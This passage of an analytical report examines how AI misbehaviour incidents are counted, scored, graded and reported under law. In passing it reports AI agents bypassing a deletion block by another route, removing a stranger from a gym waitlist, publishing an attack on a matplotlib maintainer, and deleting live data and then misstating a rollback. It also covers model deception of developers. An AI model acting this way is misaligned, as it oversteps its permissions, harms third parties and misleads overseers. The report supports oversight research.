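The researchers reached a similar result with a regression over all 152 days. Daily incidents grew by about 47 per cent a month, or about 27 per cent after the researchers allowed for the volume of both kinds of post. They also calculated that chance would produce so large a difference between the first and last months less than once in a billion times if nothing had changed. That calculation treats each day as independent, which is doubtful if reports prompt one another, but the rise is far too big to be luck. The test can't distinguish between the other explanations.

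### How often would the scoring model have to be wrong?

Only one screened post in about 205 scored 5 or more. As with reports of any rare failure, even a scoring model that is almost always right could fill the list largely with mistakes. A mistake here means a post that scored at least 5 but that a careful reader would have scored lower. (A post can deserve its 5 and still be untrue, if the user misunderstood what happened or faked the screenshot.)

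| Share of irrelevant posts that the model wrongly scores 5 or more | Mistakes among 183,420 posts | Share of the 895 that would be mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 18 | 2% |
| 0.05% | 92 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 183 | 20% |
| 0.25% | 459 | 51% |
| 0.49% | About 895 | All of them |

The researchers checked the model on 52 hand-picked posts, which included examples of each behaviour and some irrelevant ones. Two experts scored the posts, and the researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce, 1 is perfect, and large disagreements count for more than small ones. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, the highest of nine models.

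Comparing nine models on 52 posts was a sensible way to choose one, although the winner's score probably owed a little to luck. The set was too small to measure an error rate of one in 200. Even if all 52 had been irrelevant posts drawn at random, a model that wrongly passed 0.49 per cent of such posts would have had a 78 per cent chance of making no mistakes. To rule out a rate that high with 95 per cent confidence, the researchers would have needed about 610 random irrelevant posts without a mistake. MIT also compared language models with two expert reviewers for its incident tracker, but rare cases are less of a problem there because the AI Incident Database's editors have already picked out the incidents.

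The count is also sensitive to small differences in judgement. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so only 182 would remain if the model had scored every post one point lower. In their check, the two experts discussed a post only when their scores differed by more than two points, even though a one-point change would be enough to remove three-quarters of the incidents.

None of this makes it likely that all 895 posts were mistakes. The published examples include several that a careful reader would probably accept, and the instructions push the model towards low scores. But the true share of mistakes could be 2 per cent or 50 per cent, and the check isn't enough to determine which.

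A constant error rate, however, cannot explain the rise. Mistakes would grow only as fast as the screened posts, 1.7-fold, and would make any faster growth in real cases look smaller than it was. Suppose half of the first month's 65 incidents were mistakes. At the same rate, the last month would contain about 56 mistakes and 263 real cases. Real cases would then have grown about eightfold.

The error rate may have changed even though the same model scored the whole period, because the posts themselves may have changed. As an invented example, suppose the model wrongly passes 0.1 per cent of complaints about chatbots but 2 per cent of complaints about agents, because agents' long records of commands look more like evidence. If posts about agents rose from 5.7 per cent of the screened posts in the first month to 26 per cent in the last, false incidents would rise from about 65 to 318, which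 would account for the entire rise. This is an extreme case, because a 2 per cent error rate is high for a model with such cautious instructions, but a smaller shift of the same kind could explain part of the rise.

### What else may have changed

More people were using agents by March. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list nine launches of agentic models or software during the study, including OpenClaw in November 2025 and new coding models from OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. They don't know how much use grew. If use tripled, that alone would raise incidents from 65 to 195, leaving a further 1.6-fold rise.

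The newer models were also more capable, which could raise or lower the count. A more capable model makes fewer clumsy mistakes, but users give it wider permissions and longer tasks, and it may find a way around a restriction that would have stopped an older model. One agent in the study recognised that it was blocked from deleting files and found another way to delete them. A less capable agent might have stopped at the block, leaving no incident for anyone to post about.

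Users may also have got better at documenting failures. The scoring depends so heavily on transcripts that the same failure would score 0 if a user only described it in October, and 5 if the user attached a screenshot in March. Agents make failures easier to document because they leave a list of commands on the screen that users can copy.

The search terms may have favoured the later months, because a list written in March will tend to match what people were saying then. For example, the terms include the names of OpenClaw and Moltbook, which did not exist when the study period began. The effect of these two names is probably modest, since most posts about either would also have mentioned AI.

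Publicity probably contributed to the rise in reports too. The story of the deleted emails broke in February, within the last month of the study, and was the most widely shared of the period. Merging duplicates reduced its 112 posts to one incident, but could not remove reports from other people who read the story, checked their own agents and found something.

The last possibility is that agents misbehaved in a larger share of sessions. The researchers do not claim this, though most readers will take a 4.9-fold rise to mean it. They write that their method cannot reliably track changes in how inclined models are to scheme, because it does not count the sessions in which a model could have schemed but didn't.

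### The count in July 2026

The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026. That was 93.67 per cent more than in June, according to Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, so June must have had 158.

These figures look less like a steady climb when compared with the earlier study. The daily rate was 10.0 incidents in the last month of that study, 5.3 in June and 9.9 in July, which had 306 incidents in total. If the Observatory counted the same way throughout, its daily rate roughly halved between the end of the winter and June, then returned to its earlier level in July. If the 47 per cent monthly growth had continued, July would have had more than 1,900 incidents.

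The fall in reports needs explaining as much as the rise does. People probably didn't halve their use of AI agents during the spring. Models may have started to behave better, users may have tired of posting about failures that no longer surprised them, or the researchers may have changed their searches. Only the first explanation would mean that agents were failing less often.

News of the break-in at Hugging Face came out on 16 July. If publicity explains the whole increase, the first 15 days of July would have continued at June's rate, with about 79 incidents, and the remaining 16 days would have had about 227. That is about 14 a day, or 2.7 times June's rate. A jump of this size is believable, since daily reports about New Zealand's thyroid tablets roughly tripled after the second television item. But if the Observatory was already recording ten incidents a day in early July, the news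 cannot have caused the increase. Checking this requires the Observatory's daily counts, because a monthly total doesn't show when the increase began.

According to Eastern Eye, the Observatory classed a growing share of incidents as more severe because of the deception or misalignment involved. This is some evidence of a real change, since publicity alone would probably bring in more trivial cases. But a newer agent writes and does more in each session, which gives a scoring model more material to find deception in.

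### Tests that would separate the explanations

The Observatory could run several tests with data it already has. For every post, the scoring model records the AI product, the type of evidence and whether the case involved an experiment. The researchers could calculate the credible share separately for agents and chatbots, and for screenshots and shared links. If each share stayed flat while a larger proportion of posts involved agents, the changing mix would explain the rise. The researchers could also repeat the search with only the terms that made sense in October to test the effect of the search list.

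Comparing when each failure happened with when it was posted can help distinguish a wave of publicity from a new fault. Publicity prompts people to report things that happened weeks or months ago, as someone evidently did with the Replit database, while a new fault produces reports about recent events. If most of the incidents posted after 16 July had happened before that date, publicity would have drawn out old failures. Users who start watching an agent more closely will also catch new failures on the day they happen, so recent dates don't prove that there is a new fault.

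**Comparison topics.** Researchers could count complaints that publicity and posting habits would affect but a change in AI agents would not, such as screenshots of ordinary backup software deleting files. If these also tripled, that would suggest people had become quicker to document lost files in general. The study's own comparison, negative posts about AI, is weaker because people can criticize a chatbot without checking anything. News-based counts don't help much either. The AI Incident Database added 101 records for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 148 for May to July 2026, but the earlier batch included events that had surfaced late, and the database draws on the same headlines that prompt users to post.

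In a blind audit, reviewers could read all 65 incidents from the first month and a random 100 from the last, shuffled with rejected posts and with dates and scores removed. If they judged 80 per cent of the first month's incidents to be real but only 50 per cent of the last month's, the real growth would be from 52 to about 160, or threefold. The blinding would be imperfect because a mention of OpenClaw shows that a post is not from early October. The rejected posts matter because the model may also miss real cases. Even if reviewers found none in a random 1,000 rejected posts, there could be as many as 550 among all 182,525 that the model rejected.

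Company logs can confirm whether a reported event happened, and other organisations' records sometimes can too. Eastern Eye describes an OpenClaw agent that removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class in Australia to give its user the place. The gym's booking system would presumably show the removal. If such records confirmed a smaller share of reports during a surge, false reports would account for part of the rise.

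Reports could be compared with the amount of use if companies published weekly sessions for each product. The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. For example, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither figure measures the risk to someone using an AI system, because both are based on news articles rather than uses. The Observatory's share of screened posts has the same weakness.

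The table shows what each explanation would predict if it were the only thing that had changed.

| What changed | Failure rate in a random sample of sessions | Typical gap between event and report | Complaints about ordinary software | Share of reports that logs confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sessions | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| More failures per session | Higher | Same | Same | Higher |
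| Publicity makes users look and post | Same | Longer | Probably higher | Higher or lower |
| Users or the scoring model make more mistakes | Same | Same | Perhaps higher | Lower |

Only the random sample of sessions measures the failure rate directly, because it includes failures that nobody noticed. According to Common Dreams, the researchers argue that governments should track AI misbehaviour much as they monitor disease outbreaks. Epidemiologists have a similar problem, since more testing finds more cases even if no more people are ill. One solution is to test a random sample of the population, including people who feel well. AI companies could likewise check a random sample of sessions every month, using the same method each time. The sample would have to be large. If agents delete the wrong files in one session out of 10,000, a sample of 10,000 would typically contain one case or none,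 too few to reveal even a doubling of the rate. A million sessions would contain about 100 cases, and a rise to 200 would be clear.

### Comparing reports when nobody knows the amount of use

Drug regulators often have to judge reports without knowing how many people took a medicine. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data with reports to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients can report side effects themselves. For such data, regulators use disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of complaints about one drug with the mix about all the others. A common version is the proportional reporting ratio:

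ratio = share of this drug's reports that mention the side effect / share of all other drugs' reports that mention it

The same calculation works for AI products. Suppose the imaginary coding agent has 200 reports, and 40 of them (20 per cent) are about deleted files. All other agents together have 2,000 reports, and 100 of them (5 per cent) are about deleted files. The ratio is 20/5, or 4. Under one widely used rule, a ratio of at least 2 is a signal worth investigating if there are at least three cases and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation.

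An agent can have a ratio of 4 without being four times as likely to delete files. If it works well in every other respect, it will attract few other complaints, so deletions will make up a large share of its reports even if they are rare. The ratio shows what is unusual about a product's complaints, but finding the cause requires further investigation.

The ratio is useful in a surge because anything that multiplies all reports equally cancels out. If twice as many people use every agent, or everyone becomes twice as likely to complain about everything, the ratio stays at 4. Publicity seldom increases all reports equally. The invented figures below illustrate this, with the agents' actual behaviour the same in every row.

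| What happens | Deletion reports, coding agent | Deletion reports, other agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any publicity | 40 of 200 | 100 of 2,000 | 4.00 |
| Every kind of report doubles | 80 of 400 | 200 of 4,000 | 4.00 |
| News stories about this agent deleting files triple its deletion reports | 120 of 280 | 100 of 2,000 | 8.57 |
| News stories about other agents deleting files quadruple their deletion reports | 40 of 200 | 400 of 2,300 | 1.15 |
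| A price rise brings 300 unrelated complaints about this agent | 40 of 500 | 100 of 2,000 | 1.60 |

Publicity about one agent and one fault strengthens an existing signal or creates a false one. In New Zealand, some symptoms would have stood out in this kind of analysis partly because television had named them. The last two rows show the opposite error. The coding agent still deletes files as often as before, but its ratio has dropped below 2, so an analyst who relied on the rule would stop investigating.

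Analysts can reduce the distortion by recalculating the ratio without the products in the news, or without a surge of unrelated complaints about price. They can also separate reports by date. If the ratio was already 4 among reports filed before the first news story, the story did not create the signal. If the ratio first passed 2 a week after the story, analysts need to check that week's reports against logs before treating them as evidence of a new fault.

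## How incident databases decide what to record

A monthly total or reporting ratio can be no more reliable than the database behind it. Two databases built from the same news can have very different totals because they use different rules for what counts as an incident.

### The AI Incident Database's rules

The AI Incident Database issued a new editorial guide on 1 October 2026. Its governing principle is that editors record public allegations of harm or near harm without ruling on whether they are true. A record therefore shows that someone made a specific claim in a public source.

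Editors ask five questions before they create a record. The examples in the table are invented.

| Question | A report that passes | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a specific event? | The coding agent deleted a customer's folder on 3 May | Coding agents are getting careless |
| Can the editor identify an AI system? | The customer was using the coding agent | Files vanished and nobody knows what was running |
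| Did the AI system help to cause the event? | The agent ran the delete command | A thief stole the laptop that had the agent on it |
| Was there harm, or credible near harm? | The customer lost her photographs | The agent wrote a faulty line of code, which the customer noticed and threw away |
| Is the evidence adequate? | A court filing describes the deletion | A screenshot circulates and nobody can trace its origin |

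For the third question, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system doesn't have to be the main cause. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power qualifies, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually doesn't. If the coding agent's own permission setting blocked a deletion, that probably wouldn't qualify either.

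Editors need more than a large number of complaints to record an incident. If thousands of people report that a chatbot is down, editors record the outage only if it had a serious consequence, such as interrupting emergency care.

Editors prefer to base a new record on a primary document, such as a court filing or a company's disclosure. Independent reporting comes next, followed by specialist or local sources with facts that nobody else has. Firsthand social media posts rank last, as would nearly everything in the Loss of Control Observatory's count. Editors use such a post only when it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it.

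When a new article covers an old event, editors add it to the existing record instead of creating a new incident. For example, if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, editors attach the regulator's notice to the record of the blocked ambulance. Where possible, they also date each record by when the event happened, so a chart of incidents by event date can look quite different from a chart by the date editors added them.

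The most important rule during a surge of reports excludes aggregate claims. A statement that AI agents misbehaved 306 times in July would not become a record, because it does not identify the events. Editors could still record any of the 306 that passed the five tests. The rule is a presumption, and earlier practice seems to have been looser. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes including some harms spread across society, such as a report that YouTube disproportionately recommended election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. If editors now exclude more cases like that, the total will be lower regardless of how AI systems behave.

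Under the guide, editors mark disputed claims with "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly", and can drop the qualifier when a company admits the event or a court rules on it. They rarely drop it. Of the first 122 titles in Atherton's list of records added between May and July 2026, 116 contain one of these words or a close variant. In one title, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell "reportedly" filed a bankruptcy motion with AI-generated errors, though the October guide's model title for the same case omits the word. Because almost every title has a qualifier, its presence does not help readers tell a documented event from a rumour.

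### How a count became an incident

The OECD's monitor leaves these decisions to software. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the method it adopted in November 2024. A commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening. Language models label each AI-related group as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, then label the individual articles as a check. Another model writes a summary and compares it with the ten most similar existing entries to find duplicates. About 1,000 groups a day yield around ten incidents or hazards. (The same page also gives a figure of 30 a day, but ten fits better with the 330 or so a month that the monitor was adding in 2025.)

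The OECD does not verify the articles. It also warns that its monitor is likely to record an article published more than four days after the event as a separate event. The regulator's notice about the robotaxi would join an existing record in the AI Incident Database, but it could become a new incident in the OECD monitor.

In August 2026 the software created an entry from news coverage of the Observatory's July count. According to the model's reasoning, which the OECD publishes with the entry, the article described "multiple realized harms" that were "direct and significant". The model rejected the label "complementary information" because the article was mainly about the incidents themselves. However, the Observatory also counts cases that did no harm, and its total does not show how many there were.

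The entry has some justification, because the OECD defines an incident as an event or a "series of events". But the monitor then has one entry for a month of unrelated episodes and one for a single car crash, and a chart counts them equally. OECD's *Global Surge in Cyber Attacks Linked to GenAI Data Exposure and Ransomware* (2026) also treats a statistic as an incident, as happened with the Observatory's figures. It records a worldwide rise in cyberattacks, on the grounds that office use of generative AI increases the risk of leaks. The cyberattack entry would probably fail the AI Incident Database's tests for a specific event and for an AI system that helped to cause it.

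A single screenshot can add to both databases' totals this way. A developer posts it on X, and the Observatory's software accepts it as one of 306 incidents. A journalist reports that total. Software then groups the news articles and labels them an incident, which increases the OECD's total. If another journalist reports that the OECD's figures are also rising, readers will seem to have two sources for the same trend, though both are based on the same posts.

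### Why 148 and 306 measure different things

The AI Incident Database added 148 records in three months, or about 49 a month, while the Observatory found 306 incidents in July. The two collections mostly count different things, so this gap does not mean that the database is missing five incidents out of six.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Loss of Control Observatory |
|---|---|---|---|
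| One entry is | A specific event with alleged harm or near harm | A group of news articles that software labels an incident or hazard | An event in which an AI system appeared to scheme or disobey, with or without harm |
| Main source | News and public documents | News | Posts on X |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models | Mainly language models |
| Volume | 148 from May to July 2026 | About 330 a month in 2025 | 306 in July 2026 |

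Atherton groups 27 of the 148 records under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence and 12 under sexual imagery. Only 11 fall under agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and several of those involve criminals using AI rather than an AI system disobeying its user. The periods also differ, since only six of the first 122 records listed have an event date in July 2026, and Atherton held several agent incidents from the end of that month for the next batch.

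The number of people involved can also vary widely between entries. On X, 112 posts described the OpenClaw agent's deletion of a user's emails. The Observatory's study counts this as one incident, and the AI Incident Database has one record of it. Another record covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake.

The OECD's 330 a month is close to the Observatory's 306 only by coincidence. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* presents its findings as patterns of media coverage, which fairly describes what a count based on news can show.

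### Trends in severity

When counts are hard to compare, an analyst might look at whether incidents are getting more severe. MIT's tracker is meant to help with this by using a language model to rate each incident's severity. In June 2026, MIT reported a pilot test of how consistently people make the same judgement. Two expert reviewers separately rated 10 incidents for ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was only 0.31, compared with 0.70 on a similar scale for the two experts who checked the Observatory's scoring.

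The figure is imprecise because it comes from only 10 incidents, and it may understate how much the reviewers agreed. Most incidents probably involve only a few of the ten harms, and when nearly all the ratings are the same, two people can agree on most of them and still score low on this measure. But the result suggests that experts reading the same reports can differ a good deal about how bad an incident was.

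When MIT compared language models with the ratings that the experts settled on after discussion, several matched or exceeded the human figure, which is a low standard. Haiku 4.5, one of the models that exceeded it by the most, gave the same answer in repeated runs only 69 per cent of the time, averaged over all kinds of label. On a different label, the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, four of the eight models agreed with the experts less than would be expected by chance. Clearer instructions brought Opus 4.6 up to the human level, but MIT developed and tested those instructions on the same 10 incidents. It plans to set aside other incidents for a proper test.

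Unreliable labels can hide a real trend or create a false one. Suppose a database adds 1,000 incidents a year, of which 50 are severe. A model correctly labels 70 per cent of the severe ones and wrongly labels 5 per cent of the rest as severe.

| | Truly severe | Correct "severe" labels | Wrong "severe" labels | Total labelled severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50 | 35 | 48 | 83 |
| Severe incidents double | 100 | 70 | 45 | 115 |
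| Nothing changes except the model, which now mislabels 10% of the rest | 50 | 35 | 95 | 130 |

A doubling of severe incidents looks like a rise of 39 per cent, while a change in the model that rates them looks like a rise of 57 per cent. AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a tool that sends each incident to the latest version of Claude Sonnet, so different models may have rated incidents added at different times. MIT intends to relabel the whole collection with one model and one set of instructions. This would remove the false jump but leave the random errors, which make real trends look smaller than they are.

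### Admit everything, or verify first

A database can accept every report and label it, or accept only verified reports. Britain's Yellow Card scheme takes the first approach, letting patients and doctors report a reaction if they only suspect that a medicine caused it. This suits a system meant to give early warning, but its totals include reactions that the medicine may not have caused.

The CVE list, a public catalogue of security flaws in software, gives each flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it the same way. If a software maker denies that a flaw is a security problem, the entry can stay on the list with the tag "disputed". If an entry turns out to be a duplicate or a mistake, its number stays on the list, marked "rejected", and is not reused. Anybody who finds that number in an old document can look it up and see that the entry was rejected. If an AI incident database deletes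 a discredited record, copies of the claim will still circulate with nothing to correct them.

France's space agency has a unit, GEIPAN, that investigates before it classifies. It studies reports of strange things in the sky, and GEIPAN's *A classification methodology consolidated over decades* sets out four main classes:

- A: investigators have identified what the witness saw.
- B: they have probably identified it.
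- C: they could not identify it because they had too little information.
- D: they could not identify it even after an investigation with adequate evidence.

Investigators score how strange a sighting is by subtracting the probability of the best ordinary explanation from 1. A light that is 90 per cent likely to be Venus scores 0.1. If a sighting scores above 0.5, no ordinary explanation is good enough, but investigators put it in class D only if the evidence is plentiful and reliable. Stranger sightings need better evidence. A strange sighting with poor evidence goes into class C.

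Of 3,208 cases, GEIPAN puts 1,000 in class C and 102 in class D. It would be true to say that a third of sightings remain unidentified, counting both classes, but only the class D cases, 3 per cent of the total, stayed unexplained after proper investigation. Even those may be explained later, as 50 old D cases were when GEIPAN reinvestigated them in 2017. GEIPAN's finer scale has a class for unexplained cases with strong evidence. GEIPAN (2025) reports 0.00 per cent of cases in that class, but most D cases have not been subdivided this way.

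Investigating reports thoroughly takes a lot of time. GEIPAN takes on about 200 cases a year, and a single case can take up to 250 hours. If an AI incident database verified every report before publishing it, it would publish little and might miss most real failures. In the earlier example, customers sent 220 reports about the coding agent, and 20 were true. If investigators could get decisive evidence, such as logs, for a quarter of the reports, and those were typical of the rest, the database would confirm about 5 of the true reports and leave out about 15.

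| Policy | What the public sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everything without grades | 220 reports | 200 of them are false |
| Verify before admission | 5 incidents | 15 real failures are missing |
| Admit everything with grades | 5 confirmed, 50 refuted and 165 with too little information | Somebody has to do the grading |

The graded list, unlike the other two, also lets readers estimate how many of the undecided reports are true. Since 5 of the 55 reports that investigators could settle were true, perhaps 15 of the other 165 are too. The estimate is rough, and it fails if the company provides logs only when they clear its product.

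GEIPAN's classes show how well investigators understand a case, so a sighting that turns out to be an aeroplane gets an A. Grades for AI incidents would also have to show whether the claim was true. One possible set is:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A record that does not depend on the reporter's word or the AI system's supports the claim | Replit's agent deleted live data |
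| Probable | The evidence clearly favours the claim but does not settle it | The agent's false statement about the rollback came from ignorance |
| Too little information | The evidence needed to judge the claim is missing | The agent in a customer's screenshot deleted her photographs |
| Unresolved after investigation | Investigators had good evidence and still could not decide | Who flew the drones over Picatinny Arsenal |
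| Refuted | Good evidence shows that the claim is false | A simulated drone killed its operator |

Paeth and colleagues describe a similar scheme, already in use on a small scale, that marks the technical cause of an incident as "known" or "potential" and keeps the passage of text behind each judgement. In 2024 it covered 188 of the more than 750 incidents in the database. They also point out that some facts cannot be recovered even when reporting is compulsory, because a company may not have kept the logs. Some cases would therefore keep the grade "too little information" permanently.

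### Grading the attack on a matplotlib maintainer

A case from February 2026 shows how grades would change as evidence arrives. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting program. An account called MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to the code, and he turned it down because the project wanted contributions from people. A blog under the MJ Rathbun name then published a long post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping".

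Three claims need separate grades: that the attack appeared, that an AI agent wrote and published it, and that no person told the agent to do so.

Anyone could confirm the first claim by reading the post. The second was already probable. On 12 February the programmer Simon Willison judged that the code offer was clearly AI-generated and that the account was running on OpenClaw (Willison, 2026). The third claim made the story famous, but there was almost no evidence for it. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* argued against it. An earlier post on the blog looked like a template, with blanks such as "[topic]" to fill in, and Gizmodo thought that somebody had directed the agent to produce exaggerated posts. The template shows that somebody, or the agent itself, had planned to blog regularly, but not that anybody had asked for an attack.

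Shambaugh next examined the account's public activity and reports in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that it worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, day and night, and published the attack eight hours in. This is strong evidence that software was running the account, since few people could keep that up. But it provides almost no evidence about the third claim, because an operator can type an instruction in a few seconds, and the activity would look much the same with or without one.

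The operator then came forward anonymously. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces the statement, which describes a "social experiment" with very little supervision. In it, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The statement appeared on the agent's own blog, so it likely came from the real operator, but this also shows that its writer could publish there at will. One sentence reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", probably because the writer left out a "not".

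The statement included the file of instructions that defined the agent's character. In the file, the agent was described as a "scientific programming God" that should not "stand down" if it was right. These instructions make an unprompted attack easier to believe, although the operator could have altered the file before publishing it. The agent could also edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared. If the file is genuine, somebody may have made the agent combative even if nobody told it to attack.

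Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that there was no agent. By his estimates, then, it was 95 per cent likely that an agent wrote the post.

| Evidence | The attack appeared | An AI agent wrote and published it | No person directed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post and the code offer | Confirmed | Probable | Too little information |
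| The 59-hour activity record | Confirmed | Probable, with stronger evidence | Too little information |
| The operator's statement and the instruction file | Confirmed | Probable, close to confirmed | Probable, but only just |

Another grader might reasonably leave the last cell at "too little information" because the new evidence comes from an anonymous person with a reason to play down their own part. The operator's messages to the agent would probably settle the question. The companies whose models the agent used might have some of those messages, but the operator switched between several providers so that none would see everything.

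In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, the only sign of all this uncertainty is the word "allegedly" in the title, which describes the agent as having "allegedly" published the post. Four of the entry's six reports are Shambaugh's own blog posts, and the other two are The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) and a retraction notice, so they do not amount to six independent accounts. The description states that nobody had identified the operator, which is still correct, but it omits that the operator had come forward, even though the post about this is one of the six reports.

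The technology site Ars Technica issued the retraction after publishing quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI system had made up. The database rightly recorded this as a separate incident because it was a different event with a different harm. Shambaugh complained that the retraction notice was too vague and that some readers had taken it to mean the attack on him was false. If each claim had its own grade, an editor could mark the quotations as refuted and leave the grades for the attack unchanged.

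### Should the grades be public?

One reason to publish grades is that other people reuse the data. A researcher could count only confirmed incidents, or check whether a surge consists mainly of cases with too little information. If each grade came with a note of the missing evidence, companies and witnesses would know what to supply. A grade could also be fairer to the accused than the word "allegedly", which doesn't show how thoroughly a claim has been investigated.

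But naming a company or person in a record can harm them whatever grade the claim receives. A company listed under "too little information" may lose customers who read only the headline, and trackers that copy the record may drop the grade. Security lists already have this problem. One incident in Atherton's list is an AI-assisted threat report that allegedly got a business's web domains blocked. The AI Incident Database's guide tells editors to avoid naming a harmed person when the name adds nothing, and not to guess which company's model was involved. A graded database could also withhold the names of private individuals accused of misusing AI until the claim is at least probable.

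Grades could also discourage companies from sharing evidence. McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies avoid keeping written accounts of harm because plaintiffs can obtain them in court. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and hoped companies would contribute to it, but after eight years few have. A public grade of "confirmed" would give plaintiffs another document to cite, and often only the company can supply the log needed to justify that grade. A company could keep an incident at "too little information" by staying silent. The Post Office and Fujitsu could have kept the sub-postmasters' cases at that grade for years. Databases should therefore record with each grade who holds the missing evidence and whether they have refused to release it.

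A grade of "too little information" may also discourage reporters. Someone who has lost her photographs could take it as a polite way of calling her a liar, much as some Eltroxin patients heard that their symptoms were all in their minds. Going public already harms some reporters. Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* describes the "tremendous cost" to Shambaugh's privacy, and he had better evidence than most. GEIPAN keeps its witnesses anonymous and grades the sighting rather than the person. An AI database could do the same, and could tell reporters what would change the grade, such as a link to the conversation or the time the files disappeared.

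Graders will also disagree, as MIT's reviewers did about severity. Graders might agree more often on whether evidence exists, which is easier to judge than severity, but nobody has tested that. Before publishing grades, a database could have two editors grade the same 100 incidents separately and report how often they differed. It would also need to date and explain each grade, since an outdated grade could mislead readers more than no grade.

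## What regulators can do before the facts are known

Regulators facing a surge of reports can't leave a claim at "too little information" for years, as the editors of a database can, because doing nothing is also a decision, and people may be coming to harm while investigators wait for the logs. How much regulators can do depends on what the law requires companies to tell them and what it lets them demand.

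### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest reporting duty, but most of it has yet to take effect. Article 73 obliges providers of "high-risk" AI systems to notify national authorities of serious incidents, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains. Under the Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report once it finds a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident, even if it has no proof.

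This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it can have little practical effect until those rules apply. DLA Piper (2025) reports that the European Commission published draft guidance on the article on 26 September 2025. The Commission does not seem to have issued a final version.

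Article 55, which already applies, separately requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Omnibus also makes the AI Office the only supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

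California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
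- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The law reserves this term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from one incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model.
- Developers lose control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

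Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Because the period starts at discovery, a company that seldom searches its records can comply with the law and still report long after the incident. Anthropic didn't discover its January 2026 break-in until August, so the 15 days would have started then if the event had met the law's definition of an incident.

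Almost none of the incidents in the public databases would meet the definition. Nobody was injured when Replit's agent deleted a database, for example. To qualify, the break-in at Hugging Face would have to count as deception of the developer, and lawyers could argue over whether the test was designed to provoke it. Deception is also hard to establish within 15 days, because doing so usually requires experiments.

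New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law but sets a shorter deadline (New York State Senate, 2026). *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026) gives developers 72 hours to report after they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it has. They can't wait to finish an investigation before they report.

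| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | In practice, 2 December 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | Death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure or breach of fundamental rights | Four kinds of incident, most involving death or injury | The same four kinds |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
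| Certainty | Reasonable likelihood that the system was the cause | Discovery of an incident | Reasonable belief |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | No access through public records requests, and an anonymised annual summary from 2027 | The same, with summaries from 2028 |
| Public channel | Anyone can complain of a breach of the Act | Anyone can report an incident | Anyone can report an incident |

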